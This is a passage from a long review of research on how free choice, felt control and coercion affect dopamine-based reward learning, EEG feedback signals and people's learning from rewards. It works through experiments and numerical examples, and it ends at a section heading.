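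The preference for choice is well established. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, a review, reports that people and animals prefer to have a choice even when it takes more effort and brings no better outcome. Brain scans of people waiting to choose are harder to interpret because they are also waiting to act. In *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, cues that signaled an upcoming choice activated the putamen, another part of the striatum, on both sides of the brain. They also activated the insula and a region that included the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare voluntary movements. Some of the response to an upcoming choice may therefore reflect preparation to act rather than pleasure.

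The evidence on responses after the outcome agrees better with the EEG results. Valori, Carnevali and colleagues (2022), in *Motivation from Agency and Reward in Typical Development and Autism*, review work in which the reward system responded more to rewards that people had caused themselves than to random ones. It also responded more when people made a real choice than when they performed a simple action. This second comparison resembles the one between picking a door and pressing the spacebar.

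### What animal experiments add

In all of these imaging experiments, the researchers decided when participants could choose, so they can conclude that the change of condition caused the change in brain activity. To show that the activity caused any learning, they would have to change it directly, which researchers mostly do in animals.

Schultz reviews experiments that use optogenetics, a method for controlling genetically modified neurons with light, to make dopamine neurons fire in a burst whenever an animal takes a particular action. Mice then poke their noses more often into the hole that triggers the burst, and monkeys come to prefer the option that triggers it. Mice also avoid a chamber where researchers inhibit their dopamine neurons. These experiments are much better evidence that dopamine can train actions than any brain scan is.

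The same bursts also train predictions. After an artificial burst has repeatedly followed a stimulus, the neurons begin to respond to the stimulus, and if the burst doesn't come, their firing drops at the moment it was due. A natural reward has the same effects. An animal can therefore learn through dopamine what will happen next as well as what to do, and a dopamine response alone doesn't show which it is learning.

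Stimulation can't show whether choosing makes the natural burst larger, because the experimenter sets the size of the burst. A researcher would have to record dopamine neurons while an animal chooses between two levers on some trials and has to press an assigned lever on others. In Schultz's account, the rapid response depends on how unpredictable the reward is, so the burst should be the same size on both kinds of trial if the animal expects the same reward.

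This comparison can mislead when animals press the levers in different proportions on free and forced trials. Suppose one lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and an animal picks the better lever on 90 per cent of free trials but has to press each equally often on forced ones. Most of its free wins come from the better lever, where a win produces a prediction error of only 0.2. A larger share of its forced wins come from the worse lever, where a win produces an error of 0.7. The average error for a win is then about 0.22 on free trials and 0.34 on forced trials, so imposed rewards would seem to cause larger bursts even if choice had no effect. Comparing free and forced wins on the same lever removes the problem.

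The researcher would also need to separate the parts of the dopamine response. According to Schultz, the neurons first fire briefly to almost any noticeable stimulus and only then signal the prediction error. Slower changes accompany movement and general arousal. If an animal pays more attention when it chooses, the initial response might grow while the prediction error stays the same. Studies of people also have to determine whether choosing strengthens a learning signal or just attention, but the timing of single neurons makes this easier to determine in animals.

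### Single neurons in the striatum and cortex

Recordings from the striatum can show more precisely what its neurons respond to. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* recorded 234 neurons in the caudate and putamen of two macaques, and 240 in the anterior cingulate cortex. The monkeys first made a choice that could lead to two situations. It usually led to one, but 30 per cent of the time it led to the other. They then chose again and saw a symbol for a large, medium or small reward.

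Striatal neurons fired more when the current reward was larger and less when the previous reward had been larger, as a prediction error should. With a learning rate of 0.3, a previous reward of 1 instead of 0 raises the expectation by 0.3, so the next error is 0.3 lower. Neurons in the anterior cingulate responded strongly to reward but didn't show these opposite responses to current and previous rewards.

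The caudate could also give credit to an action the monkey had not taken. Suppose option A usually leads to a red room and option B to a blue one, and a monkey takes A, lands in the blue room by chance and finds a large reward. A learner that understands the task should now favour B. Neurons in the caudate reversed their estimates of the two options after these rare transitions. This is hard to reconcile with the simple view of the caudate as an actor that reinforces whatever the animal has just done. It also goes beyond the model-free learning that Hassall and colleagues had in mind. But the monkeys were choosing for themselves, so the result doesn't show what the neurons would do if a computer made the choices.

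### Controlling something unpleasant

Researchers can also give an animal control over something unpleasant. In a yoked experiment with electric shocks, one animal can end each shock with an action such as turning a wheel, and its partner receives shocks of the same length whatever it does. If the researchers assign the two roles at random and the groups then differ, the amount of shock can't explain the difference.

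Control is not the only difference between the two animals. The first animal moves with a purpose, and its own movement signals that the shock is about to stop, while its partner gets no such signal. Giving the partner a tone just before each shock ends would help separate the effects of control and prediction, as a countdown would in Mochida and colleagues' experiment. Control over a shock is also useful by definition, unlike a choice between two identical doors.

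*Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* compared brain activity while people waited for unpleasant sounds that they could or could not control. Expecting control increased activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the left ventral striatum and a part of the brainstem that contains dopamine neurons. Leotti and Delgado found no such average increase in the striatum when people faced losing money. One possible reason is that control over a noise can bring relief, whereas choosing between two keys doesn't help a person who can't tell which is better. If so, the prospect of useful control may engage the reward system whether the outcomes are good or bad, while a choice without useful control appeals mainly when there is something to gain.

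### How the scans compare with the scalp recordings

In imaging and EEG studies, choosing can strengthen the brain's response to rewards, but people still process rewards they didn't choose. In the juice experiment, activity in the ventral striatum reflected prediction errors even when the computer chose, and people in Giersiepen's forced blocks learned which item was better.

Of the two parts of the striatum, the caudate looks more like the reward positivity, because both give a clear signal when people choose and little or none when a computer chooses. The scalp response may therefore reflect the part of the prediction error that trains the actor, while the critic keeps learning without a detectable scalp signal. This would also explain how people learned in the forced blocks without a detectable reward positivity.

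In the experiments by McDougle, Mushtaq and their colleagues, bad movements had opposite effects on the striatum and the scalp response, which makes this hard to accept. The monkey recordings also raise doubts about the route from the striatum to the scalp. Neurons in the anterior cingulate fired less after larger rewards, which fits Holroyd and Coles's idea that dips in dopamine disinhibit this region. But these neurons began to distinguish rewards only about 410 milliseconds after the symbol appeared, compared with 160 to 190 milliseconds in the striatum. The human reward positivity comes at around 250 milliseconds. The delay is a problem for the proposed route but doesn't rule it out, because monkeys looking at symbols may simply be slower to distinguish rewards than people looking at arrows.

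Recording EEG and fMRI together in a version of Giersiepen's experiment would test the proposed link with the caudate more directly. If prediction errors in the caudate were as weak as the reward positivity in forced blocks with useful feedback, the two signals might well have a common source. If the caudate's prediction errors instead returned when the feedback was useful, the caudate would be responding to what people could learn, and the reward positivity would reflect some other aspect of choosing.

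## Reports and timing judgements of being in control

The feeling of being in control may be one aspect of choosing that matters. If this feeling strengthens the brain's response to wins and losses, the response should be larger when people feel more in control. Hassall and colleagues couldn't test this with their 2019 door games, because they varied choice and inferred agency from it, without asking players how much control they felt.

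Other researchers ask people how much control they feel, usually with a rating scale. In *The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency*, 58 people gave average ratings of 5.51 on active trials and 2.56 on passive ones, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their ratings on active trials fell from about 5.7 to 5.3 as the delay in the task grew from half a second to 1.25 seconds.

Giersiepen points out that most studies ask only one question about felt control, so a low rating could concern the choice, the outcome or both. In her EEG experiments, she asked about the two separately. Free choice raised both ratings, but it raised the rating for the choice more than the rating for the outcome.

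Participants were right to feel less control over the outcome when the computer chose, because they could not then affect their chance of winning. When they chose freely, their control was the difference between the two items' chances of winning. The better item won 75 per cent of the time, so if the worse one won 25 per cent of the time, that difference was 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

### Where the feeling comes from

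According to the comparator model, the motor system predicts what each movement will look and feel like, and the brain compares this prediction with what the person then sees and feels. For example, a player who pushes the mouse to the right expects the cursor to move right. If it does, the movement feels like their own, but if the cursor drifts left, the mismatch weakens that feeling.

This mismatch is a prediction error about movement rather than reward. Suppose a player clicks on the left door, the cursor moves exactly as expected, and a red arrow appears. The movement error is zero, but the reward prediction error is negative. Comparing movements therefore can't explain why people would feel more in control after winning than after losing. It also gives little reason to expect choice to matter, since people can carry out an instructed movement as accurately as a chosen one.

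The door games test indirectly whether such comparisons produce the feeling of control and that feeling sets the size of the reward positivity. If so, players who pressed the spacebar should have had a larger reward positivity than players who kept their hands off the keyboard, because only the key-press trials included a movement to compare with anything. But the key press made no visible difference to the size of the reward positivity.

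People may also infer afterwards whether they were in control, from how well the result fits what they did. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) associates this idea with the psychologist Daniel Wegner, among others. On this view, the inference can draw on the instructions and on the result itself, so winning can affect it even when the movement is the same.

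The cue integration account combines the two. It proposes that the brain weighs each source of evidence about control by how reliable it is. In a simple version:

felt control = w × movement evidence + (1 − w) × outcome evidence

Suppose felt control is a weighted average of evidence from the movement, with weight w, and evidence from the outcome, with weight 1 − w. A win counts as 0.9 and a loss as 0.3. If the cursor moves smoothly and w is 0.8, losing instead of winning lowers felt control by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the cursor jitters, the movement is less reliable evidence, so w drops to 0.5 and losing lowers felt control by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Outcomes should therefore affect felt control more when movements are hard to control.

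### Judging the time between an action and its effect

When people rate how much control they felt, they may give the answer they think the researcher wants, or one they reasoned out afterwards. Many researchers therefore also measure intentional binding, the tendency to judge the delay between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was. Suppose a tone follows a key press after 250 milliseconds. If people judge the delay as 180 milliseconds when they press the key themselves and 230 milliseconds when a machine moves their finger, the binding effect is 50 milliseconds. Researchers often take a larger effect as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

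Researchers dispute whether binding measures agency at all. A voluntary key press is also an obvious cause of the tone and makes the tone easy to predict. People might judge two events as closer together in time because they believe one caused the other. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change how much agency people have while keeping the relation between action and effect the same. Giersiepen cites a 2023 study by Gutzeit and colleagues as evidence that the difference in binding can disappear under these conditions. Kaiser and colleagues add that attention and predictable timing can also affect binding.

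Binding and ratings don't always agree. In a doctoral thesis on sequences of actions and events, Muth found that free choice changed the perceived timing of outcomes. But knowing that they had caused a sequence did not make people feel more in control or more inclined to claim authorship. A shorter judged delay is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that someone feels in control.

### Acting under orders

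A person under orders still acts and may feel strongly about the consequences, so studying orders allows a comparison that the door game doesn't. Niu and colleagues had 27 people decide whether to give a stranger in the next room a painful electric shock in exchange for 0.5 yuan. (The stranger was an assistant and received no shocks.) In free blocks, participants could always decline. In coerced blocks, a red frame appeared on half of the trials, and on those trials participants had to give the shock or the experiment would end. After each key press, participants heard a pleasant or unpleasant sound and estimated how long it had taken to arrive.

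| Measure | Free | Coerced |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control, from 1 to 7 | 5.07 | 3.78 |
| Judged delay before a pleasant sound | 372 ms | 371 ms |
| Judged delay before an unpleasant sound | 373 ms | 397 ms |

Under coercion, people rated their control 1.29 points lower. They also judged the delay before the sound as about 11 milliseconds longer on average, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.15). Niu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Caspar and colleagues in which people under orders did judge the delay as longer. In Niu and colleagues' own experiment, the type of sound affected these judgements only in coerced blocks, where people judged the delay as 26 milliseconds shorter before pleasant sounds than before unpleasant ones.

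People's ratings did not correlate significantly with their time judgements. With 27 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the ratings suggest that coercion clearly reduces the sense of agency, while the time judgements suggest that whether it does depends on the sound.

The coercion was also only partial. Participants gave shocks on about 65 per cent of the trials in coerced blocks, but the red frame accounted for shocks on only 50 per cent. On the other trials, they apparently decided for themselves and gave a shock roughly a third of the time. Blocks made up entirely of orders might have lowered participants' sense of control further.

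Felt control differed on average between free and coerced blocks, but neither the N100 nor the N300, a later negative wave, did. The EEG results thus don't suggest that felt control simply strengthens or weakens brain responses. Between 250 and 400 milliseconds after the sound, responses to pleasant and unpleasant sounds differed by 1.73 microvolts in coerced blocks and by almost nothing in free ones. In the door game, by contrast, responses to good and bad outcomes differed more when people chose.

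However, the sounds had no effect on the money, and each block used only one type of sound, so participants could predict whether the next one would be pleasant. The N300 difference is therefore not a reward positivity, and the experiment can't show how coercion would affect one.

### How winning changes felt control

Outcomes can also influence the feeling of control, so when felt control and the brain response change together, it is hard to tell what causes what. According to Kaiser and colleagues, people fairly consistently report more control over good outcomes than over bad ones, but results for binding are mixed. In some learning tasks, bad feedback even increased binding on the next action, perhaps because people tried harder to control what they did after a mistake.

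A skilful player both wins more and has more control, so researchers have to separate the result from the performance. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, separated them by having people steer a dot past obstacles to a square that changed unpredictably between white and blue. Reaching the square counted as a success if it was white at that moment and a failure if it was blue. People therefore made much the same movements whether they succeeded or failed, yet they reported more control over the dot after a success. They also reported more control when the dot responded with less delay, and the two effects were independent.

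In *Reward-related self-agency is disturbed in depression and anxiety*, Mehta, Na and colleagues (2023) studied situations in which it was unclear who was in control. Participants pressed two keys quickly to raise a bar to a target in time to win, or avoid losing, 50 cents. The computer sometimes interfered by requiring extra presses. After each trial, participants rated who had been in control, from 1 (themselves) to 5 (the computer). On trials with mild interference, they felt more in control after wins than after losses, both in a group of 70 tested in person and in a larger online group.

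The effect was fairly large. In a statistical model of the in-person ratings, a win moved healthy participants' ratings 0.66 points towards themselves, while the strongest interference moved ratings 1.16 points towards the computer. But the mild interference varied a little, because the computer could require one to three presses for each step. People were more likely to run out of time when they needed more presses, so they may have been partly right to blame the computer for their losses. Comparing wins and losses that required the same number of presses would remove this problem. Oishi and colleagues avoided it by letting the colour of the square decide the result.

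Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, asked people whether a result was due to skill or chance. Participants tried to hit cartoon moles on a touchscreen. In some periods, success depended on hitting close enough to the centre, and in others the feedback was random. The periods changed without warning, and after each trial participants said which kind of period they thought they were in. The 51 people in the main analysis answered "skill" more often after successes than after failures.

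A small difference of this kind would be reasonable. Participants succeeded on 56 per cent of trials in skill periods and 50 per cent in random ones, so a success is weak evidence of a skill period. If both kinds of period are equally likely and a participant ignores where the hit landed, the probability of being in a skill period is about 53 per cent after a success (0.56/(0.56 + 0.50)) and about 47 per cent after a failure (0.44/(0.44 + 0.50)).

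Okamoto and colleagues used a computational model to look for further causes. In the model, a player predicts success if the hit lands within what they believe is the boundary, and failure otherwise. If the feedback contradicts the prediction, the player becomes more inclined to think the feedback is random. Suppose hits within 10 millimetres of the centre count, but a player believes the limit is 12 millimetres. When a hit at 11 millimetres fails in a skill period, the player blames chance because they expected it to succeed. People who overestimate their ability can therefore blame bad luck even if they reason consistently from their beliefs. The model suggested that people did have a distorted view of their ability, and that successes influenced their judgements more than failures did.

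*Am I in control?* (Giersiepen, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) included neutral feedback, so it can show whether gains raise felt control or losses lower it. According to Giersiepen's thesis, people performed a movement task in easy blocks and in blocks where added noise made movements harder to control. They then gained money, lost money or received neutral feedback, and rated their control over the task. The researchers told them that the feedback reflected their performance, but it did not. Losses lowered ratings more than gains raised them, although the gains were twice as large.

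This result differs from the mole game, where successes had the stronger influence, possibly because the participants were judging different things. Those in the mole game judged what had caused the feedback, whereas Giersiepen's participants judged how well they had controlled the movement. A person can believe that a game rewards skill and also feel that they have just played badly. Surprise may have contributed too, since people who overestimate their control expect to succeed and have more reason to revise their opinion after a loss.

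The experiment also tested the prediction that outcomes matter more when movements are hard to control. Feedback affected ratings about equally in easy and difficult blocks. This doesn't fit the simple weighting formula, but it matches the independent effects that Oishi and colleagues found. Giersiepen suggests that participants may have kept the two kinds of evidence apart because they moved for several seconds and received the feedback only afterwards.

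Depression may make felt control depend less on the outcome. In Mehta and colleagues' in-person experiment, a win raised felt control by about 0.39 points in people with depression or anxiety disorders, compared with 0.66 in healthy participants. In Giersiepen's experiment, people with more depressive symptoms lowered their control ratings less after losses and more in response to noise. Their ratings may have been more accurate, because the noise reduced their control and the feedback carried no information about it. However, few participants had severe symptoms, and the sample was small for comparing individuals.

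### Mistaken control and mistaken choices

The illusion of control, which the psychologist Ellen Langer described in 1975, is a more general form of this error. Giersiepen cites research showing that people tend to overestimate their control over chance events, especially when a task seems to measure performance. The instructions in the door game could easily encourage this illusion. If a larger reward positivity depends on feeling in control, it should be larger in people who believe in a useless strategy than in people who have realised that the game is random, even if both groups make the same choices.

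People can also be wrong about what they chose. In experiments on choice blindness, they pick one of two pictures, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other. Many don't notice the switch, and some explain why they preferred the picture they had turned down. Those who miss the switch presumably still feel that they made the choice, although they didn't get what they chose.

False information about an action can change the feeling of control more directly. In *Feedback about action performed can alter the sense of self-agency*, participants received feedback about their actions that was true on 60 per cent of trials. When the feedback was false, they felt less agency if a tone matched their action and more if it didn't. The 13 people in the second experiment's final analysis rated their belief in the feedback at 7.92 out of 10 on average, so they seem to have relied on it even when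 it was wrong.

A similar deception could show whether the reward positivity depends on making a choice or on believing that one has made it. In a game where the doors are easy to confuse, the program could occasionally open a door that the player did not pick. If the signal depends only on the belief, it should be as large as usual when the player misses the switch and smaller when they notice it. The act of selecting alone would not easily explain this result, because the player selects a door in both cases. But noticing the switch could also surprise or distract players, so the experimenter would need to compare it with an equally noticeable change that leaves their choice intact.

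### From one trial to the next

None of these experiments shows that how much control a person feels on a given trial predicts the size of the feedback signal on that trial. Giersiepen's EEG experiments come closest, but they compare averages between conditions. Choice affected both average felt control and the average feedback signal, while the usefulness of the computer's picks had a detectable effect only on felt control.

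Theta could be a misleading measure of felt control, because it can increase both when people have control and when something has disturbed it. An abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's conference programme reports that an intact sense of agency increased theta after people's own errors, and that corrupted feedback also increased theta when it conflicted with what people had done.

Testing the relationship from trial to trial takes some care, because no single trial contains both a win and a loss. A researcher would have to fit an equation to the voltage on every trial:

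voltage = a + b × win + c × control + d × win × control

Here "win" is 1 after a win and 0 after a loss, and "control" is the person's rating. The reward positivity is the difference between the responses to wins and losses, which is b + d × control. If b is 0.5 and d is 0.3, the reward positivity is 1.1 microvolts at a rating of 2 and 2.3 microvolts at a rating of 6. If d is zero, felt control may still raise the response to all feedback through c, but it doesn't affect the reward positivity.

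The rating should also come before the feedback. A surprising win might both increase the brain response and make the person feel more in control, so if the rating comes afterwards, d could be positive even though felt control had no influence on the response. Asking on every trial might make people think about control more, so it may be better to ask on a random selection of trials.

In September 2025, Giersiepen was working on a study that could provide some of these data. Participants choose between two items and then move a cursor to their choice, with the cursor's movement either normal or altered. On each trial, they rate their control over the movement and the outcome, and EEG records their response to gains and losses. Participants always choose freely, so the experiment could show whether changes in felt control affect the feedback signal without any change in freedom to choose.

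## How people learn from free and forced choices

If the reward positivity helps people learn the value of their actions, they should learn more from a win when they chose the option themselves than when a computer chose it for them, and they should later favour the winning option they had chosen. Researchers have tested this, mostly without recording brain activity, by having people learn from free and forced choices and then seeing which options they pick.

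### Equal results, unequal preferences

In *A reinforcement learning mechanism responsible for the valuation of free choice*, Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014) tested whether people prefer something they chose to something equally good that they had to take. Their 80 participants learned about arbitrary Japanese characters. According to Brown University (2014), where the researchers worked, each character could win or lose the participant a point, and the chance of winning ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

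The experiment used two sets of six characters. On free trials, participants picked one of two characters from the first set. On forced trials, they saw two characters from the second set and had to take the marked one. The forced trials copied the free ones, so if a participant picked the 80 per cent character and won, a forced trial gave them a win with its twin in the second set. The twins therefore had the same record of wins and losses, and an ordinary learning rule would give them the same value.

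Participants then saw the characters in pairs and picked the one they thought more likely to win, without being able to rely on any mark. When a character they had chosen earlier was paired with its twin, they tended to pick the one they had chosen. This held for all three characters that usually won, but participants showed no such preference for the three that usually lost.

Earlier studies had also found that people prefer what they have chosen. In their commentary on the experiment, *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, Niv, Langdon and Radulescu point out a weakness in the simplest of these studies. Suppose a person rates two holiday destinations 7 out of 10, picks one, and then rates it 8. Choosing may have raised its value, or having to choose may have made the person think harder and realise they had liked it better all along. Cockburn and colleagues avoided this problem by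 comparing a chosen character with a twin that had the same record, rather than with the character the person had turned down.

### How choosing could amplify a reward

Cockburn and colleagues explain the preference as a side effect of how the brain assigns credit. Dopamine reaches much of the striatum at once, but only the connections that produced the rewarded action should grow stronger. In their model, one part of the substantia nigra, a structure in the midbrain, releases the dopamine, and another part suppresses both movement and dopamine release. When the striatum's signals in favour of one action are strong enough, they lift this suppression. The action then goes ahead, and an unexpected reward produces a larger burst of dopamine.

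The larger burst acts on two pathways through the striatum, a "go" pathway that promotes an action and a "no-go" pathway that holds it back. An unexpected reward strengthens connections in the go pathway and weakens them in the no-go pathway. In the model, both changes are larger after a free choice.

A simpler learner that keeps one value for each character shows how equal records can lead to unequal values. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the learning rate is 0.3, and both twins start with a value of 0.5. Each twin wins twice, loses once, then wins twice more. For the freely chosen twin, the learner multiplies every positive prediction error by 1.5.

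| Result | Forced: error | Forced: new value | Free: error after amplification | Free: new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| win | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| win | 0.350 | 0.755 | 0.413 | 0.849 |
| loss | −0.755 | 0.529 | −0.849 | 0.594 |
| win | 0.472 | 0.670 | 0.609 | 0.777 |
| win | 0.330 | 0.769 | 0.335 | 0.877 |

The chosen character ends up at 0.88 and its twin at 0.77, so the learner will usually prefer the chosen one. But on the last trial, the amplified error is hardly larger than the ordinary one, because the learner already expects more from the chosen character, so a win is less surprising. If the reward positivity followed the amplified error, the effect of choosing would be easiest to see early in learning.

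Amplification has less effect on a bad character at first. With the opposite results (two losses, a win and two more losses), the chosen character ends at 0.29 and its twin at 0.23, about half the previous gap. But this doesn't last. After many trials, the value settles where gains and losses balance:

Q = 1.5p / (1.5p + 1 − p)

Here p is the chance of winning. The learned value of a chosen character settles around 0.86 if it wins 80 per cent of the time, and around 0.27 if it wins 20 per cent of the time. In the long run, the simple rule therefore predicts a preference for chosen characters whether they are good or bad, but Cockburn and colleagues found the preference only for rewarding characters. This may be partly because people learn to avoid the bad characters and so see few of their results. Cockburn and colleagues' own model, which has separate go and no-go pathways, did predict this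 limit.

Cockburn and colleagues also collected saliva to look for genetic differences in dopamine learning. The gene DARPP-32 affects how strongly cells in the striatum respond to dopamine. In people with one form of the gene, the preference for chosen characters was strongest when the characters won 80 per cent of the time and weakened as the chance of winning fell. In the others, it was strongest when the characters won 60 per cent of the time and weakened as the chance rose. The model reproduced both patterns when the researchers changed the balance between learning in the go and no-go pathways.

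This links the preference to learning in the striatum, but as Niv and colleagues note, the gene probably changed the learning that free choice enhances, not the size of the enhancement. The result is therefore weak evidence about what causes the enhancement. The genetic evidence is also statistically fragile. Cockburn and colleagues focused on three genes, and three independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have about a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive unless researchers correct for multiple testing.

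### Is it the prediction error?

Niv and colleagues' main objection is that the model doesn't need larger prediction errors to explain the preference. In its type of learning rule, the change in a connection depends on the dopamine signal, activity in the sending cortical cell, and activity in the receiving striatal cell. When a free choice turns out better than expected, the model multiplies the whole update by an extra factor, which could belong to any of these three.

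We can't tell from behaviour whether the brain amplified the prediction error or raised the learning rate. For the first win in the table, amplifying the error from 0.5 to 0.75 gives an update of 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. Leaving the error at 0.5 and raising the learning rate from 0.3 to 0.45 gives the same update, 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. The person will make the same choices afterwards in both cases, but their brain computed a larger error only in the first.

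Activity in the striatal cells might be higher on free trials because the value people place on a character fluctuates. If that value drifts between 0.4 and 0.6, people are more likely to pick the character when the value is at 0.6, whereas on forced trials it averages 0.5. Niv and colleagues think this would produce the strongest preference among low-value characters, but the experiment found the preference only among high-value ones, which counts against the idea.

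Attention is harder to dismiss. Niv and colleagues find it plausible that people attend more when they have to earn a reward by choosing correctly than when they follow instructions, and more attention would make the cortical cells more active. But attention should help people learn from losses too. If a free choice amplified both kinds of error by 1.5, the two sequences of results would give these values:

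| Results | Forced | Free, only positive errors amplified | Free, all errors amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| win, win, loss, win, win | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| loss, loss, win, loss, loss | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Amplifying only positive prediction errors and amplifying all prediction errors would both make people prefer chosen characters that usually win. For characters that usually lose, amplifying only positive errors would still make people slightly prefer the chosen one, while amplifying all errors would make them avoid it. Cockburn and colleagues found neither preference nor avoidance for these losing characters, which suggests a mechanism between the two, such as attention that helps people learn from all results but most from wins.

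People may also value a win more when it follows their own choice, as Giersiepen proposed to explain her EEG results. If such a win counts as 1.1 instead of 1, the learned value of a character rises from 0.80 to 0.88 if it wins 80 per cent of the time, and from 0.20 to 0.22 if it wins 20 per cent of the time. The increase is four times as large for the good character, which matches the experiment rather well without any change in how people learn. A fixed bonus for choosing, regardless of the result, fits much worse because it would raise the value of good and bad characters equally.

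Some evidence about the amplification comes from animals. *Lateralized nigrostriatal dopamine pathway activation promotes early reversal learning* reports recordings from dopamine fibres in the inner part of the dorsal striatum while mice made free and forced turns to the left and right. On free trials, activity rose more when a mouse turned away from the recorded side of its brain than when it turned towards it. This difference was absent on rewarded forced trials. At the outcome, the effect of direction was more similar across free and forced trials. Choice therefore had its clearest effect while the mice were acting, whereas the amplification theory is about what happens when the reward arrives. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because comparing directions doesn't directly measure how strongly the fibres respond to reward.

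### Good news and bad news

Cockburn and colleagues used a final test to infer what people had learned. Researchers can also estimate learning rates from choices made throughout the task. The learning rule stays the same, but the learning rate α can take four values, depending on whether the choice was free or forced and whether the result was better or worse than expected. Forced choices don't show what people prefer, so researchers have to estimate the learning rates for those trials from later free choices.

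Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and their colleagues used separate rates of this kind in four experiments with about a hundred people in total. Participants won or lost money after choices that were either free or imposed by the experimenters. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris, reports that participants gave more weight to good news than to bad news when they had chosen freely, but weighed the two equally when the experimenters had chosen for them. The bias was the same whether or not the choice required a movement, just as pressing the spacebar made no visible difference in the door game.

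The team called this the choice-confirmation bias. Psychologists had often described people's tendency to learn more from good news as optimism, but a general optimist should favour good news whoever made the choice. However, if participants were split evenly, each experiment would have had only about 25, so a small bias after forced choices could easily have gone unnoticed in any one of them.

Evidence from options that people turned down also points to confirmation. In the two experiments of *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, people sometimes saw what the rejected option would have paid as well as the result of their own choice. They learned more from good news than from bad news about the option they had taken, and the reverse about the one they had rejected. For example, a player who opens the left door and wins, then sees that the right door hid a loss, learns a lot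 from both results because both confirm the choice. Optimism would instead have led people to learn more from good news about both options.

*Prediction-error-dependent processing of immediate and delayed positive feedback* reports a median learning rate of 0.1 for positive feedback and almost exactly zero for negative feedback, and describes this as in line with a choice-confirmation bias. Ordinary optimism would produce the same numbers, so a higher learning rate for positive feedback is not enough to establish the bias. Separating the two requires a condition in which people don't choose or one that shows them the results of the option they rejected.

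(A learning rate of zero for bad news can't be a complete description of how people learn, either. The value of an option would rise after every win and never fall. Starting from zero, with a rate of 0.1, an option that wins 10 times in 50 would reach 0.65 and one that wins 40 times in 50 would reach 0.99. After enough trials, the learner would think both were practically certain to win.)

This bias could make the reward positivity larger or smaller on free trials, depending on how the bias arises, so it doesn't by itself explain why the reward positivity is larger. Suppose the learning rate is 0.3 for all forced results, the person expects 0.5, and the brain response follows the size of the update. A win then produces an update of 0.15 and a loss one of −0.15, a difference of 0.30. If choosing raises the learning rate for wins to 0.45, the difference grows to 0.375. If choosing lowers the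 learning rate for losses to 0.2, the difference shrinks to 0.25. In both cases, the person gives wins one and a half times as much weight as losses after a free choice, but only the first would produce a larger reward positivity. To predict the direction of the effect, a researcher therefore needs to know the learning rates for wins and losses on both free and forced trials.

### When the bias helps

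Chambon and colleagues also simulated learners with this bias on the same tasks. According to ENS, the bias maximised the learners' performance and made it less variable. Chambon suggests that giving extra weight to good results only when they follow from one's own actions reinforces the actions most likely to meet one's needs.

This seems to conflict with *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, where people with a stronger bias performed worse when the better option became the worse one. An example shows how both could be true. Suppose a learner values option A at 0.8 and option B at 0.5, and usually chooses the option with the higher value. With a learning rate of 0.3 for losses, two losses in a row lower A to 0.39, and the learner switches to B. With a rate of 0.1, A falls below 0.5 only after five losses in a row.

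If A really wins 80 per cent of the time, two successive losses are bad luck and the second learner is right to stay, but if A has become the worse option, that learner wastes three more trials before finding out. The bias can therefore be useful in a stable game and harmful in one that changes, so whether it is a flaw depends partly on the task.

The estimated difference between learning rates for free and forced choices also depends on the model used. Perseveration, a tendency to repeat earlier choices whatever their outcomes, could look like a failure to learn from losses.

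### Learning from instructions

People may learn less from forced choices because they dislike what they have to do. In *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, participants pressed a key with the left or right hand. One hand won 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, and the better hand changed without warning. Participants chose freely on some trials and followed instructions on others, in an unpredictable order. The odds were the same on both kinds of trial. The researchers told participants to learn equally from both and warned that disobeying instructions would reduce their earnings.

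Participants had lower learning rates after instructed choices than after free ones, and lower still when the instruction went against what they had learned. If someone thought the right hand was better, they learned less when told to use the left than when told to use the right. Having to go against one's preference therefore seems to reduce learning, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between free and instructed choices.

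A person who thinks the right hand is better will rarely choose the left, so an instruction to use the left gives them a chance to discover that the better hand has changed. If they learn less from these instructed trials, they will probably notice the change later than they otherwise would.

Chambon and colleagues found that choosing changed the balance between learning from good and bad news, which differs from a lower learning rate for all instructed results. Both effects could occur together, for example if free choices had learning rates of 0.4 for good news and 0.25 for bad news, and instructed choices had a rate of 0.2 for both. But a general reduction fits explanations based on attention or effort at least as well as one based on confirming one's choices.

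Effort matters because conflict can lower the value of a reward even when people have no choice. The paper describes an earlier experiment by Cavanagh and colleagues in which participants always had to follow instructions, but irrelevant information made the required response harder on some trials. They later preferred symbols rewarded after easy trials to those rewarded after difficult ones. If following an unwelcome instruction takes a similar effort, part of the apparent effect of agency may come from the effort of overriding one's own preference.

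The same experiment shows that outside cues can influence free choices. Arrows appeared beside the target, and although participants were supposed to ignore them, they tended to press the key the arrows pointed to, especially when they were unsure which hand was better. If Haggard is right that volition has no external trigger, choices that followed the arrows should count as less volitional than choices that went against them. Yet whether a choice agreed with the arrows had no robust effect on how much people learned from the result.

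*The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks* found a related effect in choices between tasks. People were more likely to repeat a task they had chosen than one they had been given. In two of the four experiments, rewards also had a larger effect on people's next choice after a freely chosen task. In one of the others, losses did not have a larger effect after a free choice, which again suggests that choosing matters more for good results than for bad ones. Stable preferences for one task over the other contributed to the repetition but couldn't fully explain it.

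### Giving up rewards in order to choose

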